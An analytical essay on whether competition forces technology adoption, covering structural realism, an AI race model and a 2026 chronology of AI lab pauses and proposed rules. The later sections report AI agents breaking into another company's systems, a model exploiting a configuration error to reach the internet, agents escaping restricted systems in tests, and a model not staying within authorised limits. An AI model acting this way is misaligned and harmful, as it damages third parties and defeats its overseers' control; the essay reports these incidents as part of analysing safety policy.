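Kenneth Waltz made a comparable claim about countries in *Theory of International Politics* (1979), the founding text of structural realism, which explains states' behaviour mainly by how power is distributed among them. No authority stands above states to protect them, so each has to look after itself. Waltz thought this made them alike through competition and socialisation. Competition punishes states that defend themselves badly, and the rest copy what works, as other armies copied the Prussian general staff after Prussia's victories in 1866 and 1871. Through socialisation, states come to follow common practices. The Bolsheviks took power in 1917 expecting to do without ordinary diplomacy, but within five years they were sending diplomats to conferences.

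Poland in the eighteenth century fits the theory well. It had a small army and a parliament in which a single member could block any law, and by 1795 its neighbours had divided all its territory among themselves. But Waltz himself noted that few states die, while many firms do. Tanisha Fazal found in *State Death* (2007) that about half the states that existed in 1816 later disappeared, but that this has become rare since 1945. If a state that loses no longer disappears, it has more freedom to choose, and selection can't explain much of what it does.

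In 2015, the political scientist Allan Dafoe tried to specify when rivalry determines which technologies people adopt. Some scholars think technology develops by its own logic and remakes society, while others think people shape technology to suit their purposes. Dafoe argued that each side can be right, depending mostly on the scale. A single town or government may have considerable freedom to choose what it builds and uses. But across many societies and long periods, those that adopt technologies that bring wealth or military power tend to conquer the others, outgrow them or be copied by them. He called this mechanism military–economic adaptationism.

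There is some evidence for the pressure he describes. In *Technological Change and the International System*, Milner and Solstad argue that countries adopt new technology partly to avoid attack or coercion by others. They find that over the past two centuries, countries adopted it faster when power was less concentrated in a few states.

Rivalry doesn't fully explain the adoption of technology, even in war. Gunpowder originated in China, and armies across Eurasia used it expertly, but by the 1700s Europeans were far ahead. Philip Hoffman's *Why Was It Europeans Who Conquered the World?* argues that competition alone can't account for this, since other regions had plenty of it. In his model, rulers improve their weapons by using them, so their progress depends on how much they spend on war and which weapons work against their enemies. Political incentives and military conditions pushed European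 rulers towards guns more strongly than they did rulers elsewhere.

Developed guns arrived in Japan suddenly in 1543, whereas Europeans developed them over several centuries, so comparing the two is close to an experiment. Stephen Morillo makes this comparison in *Guns and Government* and concludes that stronger government, rather than guns, was the main cause of the military revolutions that followed in both places. Rulers who could raise, pay and organise large armies changed how wars were fought, and guns were one of the tools they used.

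After the Tokugawa family unified Japan in the early 1600s, its government restricted gunmaking, and for about two centuries the country did little to improve its guns. (Historians disagree about how far Japan gave guns up, since farmers went on using them against wild animals.) Japan could do this safely because it was an island at peace, with no rival close enough to take advantage. In 1853, the United States sent warships to demand that Japan open its ports, and within a few decades Japan had a modern army and navy. Japan therefore departed from the common course for much longer than any one ruler's lifetime, but not indefinitely, which roughly fits Dafoe's distinction of scale.

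States have also given up weapons while a rival was building them, which is safer when something else protects them. The United States renounced biological weapons in 1969. The Soviet Union signed the treaty banning them in 1972 and then secretly expanded its own programme. The United States was not defeated as a result, partly because it still had nuclear weapons to deter an attack.

### Why knowing about rivals can make a race more dangerous

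AI developers may have less time than Tokugawa Japan and fewer substitutes than the United States. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which several teams try to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and µ. It then chooses its level of precautions, s, from 0 for none to 1 for complete. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus precautions finishes first. Its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 after a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works, where e measures enmity. When e is 1, a rival's success is as bad for a team as a disaster.

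With two teams, µ at 2 and e at 1, both teams take complete precautions in equilibrium if neither knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that cut its precautions from 1 to 0.9 would raise its chance of finishing first by almost 5 percentage points. But it would also add a 10% risk of disaster to the half of races it would have won anyway, leaving it slightly worse off.

Suppose everyone knows that one team has a capability of 1.5 and the other 1.2. If the leader took complete precautions, the other team could overtake it by cutting its own precautions to just under 0.7. The leader can prevent this only by cutting its precautions to 0.3, because the other team would then have to drop all precautions to catch up. The leader wins, with a 70% chance of disaster. In general, the leader's precautions equal its lead divided by e, up to a maximum of 1.

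The table shows the average chance of disaster over all possible capabilities, using their formulas with µ at 2.

| What teams know | Two teams, e = 1 | Two teams, e = 0.5 | Five teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 0% | 60% | 20% |
| Only their own | 33% | 19% | 67% | 44% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 23% | 67% | 45% |

Information raises the danger because teams can use it to see when the race is close. A team that knows neither its own capability nor its rivals' considers the average race, in which cutting corners seldom changes the result. A team that knows only its own capability takes risks when it is weak. When every team knows all the teams' capabilities, even a strong team takes risks if its rival is just behind.

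In Armstrong and colleagues' model of an AI race, more teams and more enmity usually make disaster more likely. But adding teams can reduce the risk if capability matters much more than precautions and each team knows only its own capability. Only weak teams then skimp on precautions, and a weak team rarely wins against many others.

Even in this model, refusing to race can make everyone safer. If the leader in the example insisted on complete precautions, it would lose, but the other team would win with precautions just under 0.7, and the chance of disaster would fall from 70% to about 30%. A leader with e at 1 gains nothing from this because it minds losing to the rival as much as it minds the disaster, so its own hostility limits its choices as much as the race does.

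The teams in the model also choose only once. AI companies release new models every few months, so they have repeated chances to respond to each other's restraint.

### A year of pledges and pauses

In February 2026, Anthropic, the developer of Claude and a company known for its caution, changed its rules in a way that resembles the leader's strategy in the model. Its Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the safeguards it intends to have before it builds more capable AI. In earlier versions, the company pledged to pause development if the safeguards weren't adequate, but it dropped that pledge in version 3.0. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

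But a company can drop a promise to pause and still choose to hold back. According to the sceptical blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* by Tech Trenches, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in October that the company had held back its Mythos model from February to June. He thought it had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" as a result. This is his own estimate, but it suggests that a leading company could give up months and still compete.

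Most of the other pauses followed accidents. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In August, Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) reported that OpenAI had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says that the company stopped one kind of training for two weeks and held back its largest planned run until August 28. Anthropic had also had incidents during cybersecurity tests, and its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that it paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

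In September, one of OpenAI's research models used a configuration error to reach the internet, and the company stopped training its most capable models. The pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During it, OpenAI had teams of agents try to escape its restricted systems, and some succeeded. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that training restarted on October 1, after OpenAI had fixed the flaws the agents found and barred internet access. Around the same time, OpenAI shelved the planned October release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after internal tests in which it did not reliably stay within its authorised limits, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

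These pauses may not have been departures from the best reply. A company whose agents break into other companies can expect lawsuits, investigations and nervous customers, so stopping for 11 days to repair the fault may have been in its commercial interest. The pauses do contradict the claim that even a brief stop ruins a developer, but they provide little evidence about whether a developer could stay competitive while being more careful than its own interests required.

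In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on September 12, Amodei asked the industry to coordinate so that safety work could keep up. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, quickly agreed. On November 30, Anthropic went further on its own. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, says that the risks of AI depend heavily on what developers and governments choose to do, and rejects the view that the odds are fixed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts his optimism about how AI will turn out more than he argues for it.

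Anthropic announced alongside the essay that it had put off pretraining its next model, the longest and most expensive stage of building one. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reported that pretraining would wait until at least January. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) added that the delay would last at least six weeks, that Amodei said no incident had caused it, and that the company would extend it if security hadn't improved enough. Anthropic had moved dozens of engineers from improving its models to safety and security, and was moving more than 100 other employees. Smaller research projects continued, so the company would recover some of the lost time.

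### What the delay cost, and who gained

According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" because the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic were three months ahead, that delay would use up about half of its lead. It will take longer to see whether the delay also costs the company money. The Chinese version of the UA.News article, *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*, cites a view that an extension beyond January might start to matter in the second half of 2027.

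Investors evidently didn't treat the delay as a disaster. Anthropic's share price rose 16% on the day of the essay, eleven days after the company first sold shares to the public. Tech Trenches points out that index funds had to buy the shares that day for an unrelated reason, so the rise doesn't show that investors welcomed the delay.

Products that were already finished kept coming out. Anthropic released new versions of two models on November 9, but later paused further general releases until it could better detect misuse. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported on November 5 that, by one group's account, the company was developing AI twice as fast as the year before. A six-week delay may therefore leave a company behind its plan but still progressing faster than it used to.

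Google is the company most likely to have benefited from the delay. An article hostile to Amodei, reposted by Freedom Bunker, says that Google released four new models between mid-October and November 18 and claimed first place for the last of them on an index of coding agents. But Google must have begun those models well before Anthropic announced anything, and nobody has shown that customers switched because of the delay. A six-week delay in pretraining affects models that would have come out months later, so any gain to rivals might not be visible yet.

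Outsiders also can't easily check the delay. Tech Trenches objects that no outsider saw the original date or will see training begin, and that Anthropic alone decides when it is ready. This is a fair objection to treating the delay as proof of restraint. Still, Anthropic had already told investors in the prospectus it filed on October 26 that it had put off pretraining for more than a month, and a false statement there would have legal consequences. It also warned them that safety measures could slow its progress compared with competitors, so it was treating restraint as a real disadvantage.

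Anthropic's November delay is better evidence of room to act alone than OpenAI's pauses, because Anthropic didn't blame an accident or wait for rivals to delay too. But it did face outside pressure. The delay followed a summer of break-ins, an industry argument that Amodei had started, and Altman's public agreement that developers should slow down. A company acting then could reasonably expect some sympathy from customers and regulators. Both companies are also among the leaders, and a developer that was already behind would have less of a lead to give up. None of these cases shows what would happen to a developer that stopped for a year.

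### Why the companies ask for rules

The leading companies say they would accept more restraint if others had to as well. Amodei wants the United States Congress to impose a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a developer can use a new, significantly stronger model to help build the next one, with exceptions for safety work. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version for itself. A few hours after his essay appeared, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed a flexible ceiling on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, which would rise as safety methods improved. According to UA.News, OpenAI argues that without common rules, the more careful companies will lose to the less careful ones.

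Restraint could also be profitable for AI developers, as two firms in the example market earn more when both sell less. The journalist Reed Albergotti of Semafor argues that a slowdown would suit the developers, since each improvement in capability costs far more than the last. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips they train on, says the industry doesn't need to slow down. Critics such as David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, accuse Anthropic of using fear to get rules that would protect it from competitors. The economist Alex Tabarrok doubts this, because companies usually capture their regulators slowly and out of public view, whereas the argument about AI is loud and the public is suspicious of the industry.

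Competitors who agree to slow down may be breaking the law, since courts could treat their agreement as a cartel. OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether a joint slowdown would be legal. A statute would avoid that problem, but an American one wouldn't bind developers in China, who Amodei says are rarely more than six to twelve months behind. Two 90-day waits add up to about six months. They would set American developers back by less than that, because each would restrict only one use of the newest model, but repeated waits could still use up much of the American lead if Chinese developers didn't wait too.

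Any such arrangement also needs someone to check whether developers comply. OpenAI has promised to publish regular figures on how well its models predict text, which it considers the closest thing to a measure of a model's intelligence. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that labs calculate these figures differently, which makes them hard to compare. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, comparable figures could even do harm by showing the leading developer how close its rivals are. Amodei proposes placing independent evaluators inside each company, with access like an employee's. This would be more useful for restraint, because the evaluators could report whether a company is taking the precautions it promised without revealing how far ahead it is.
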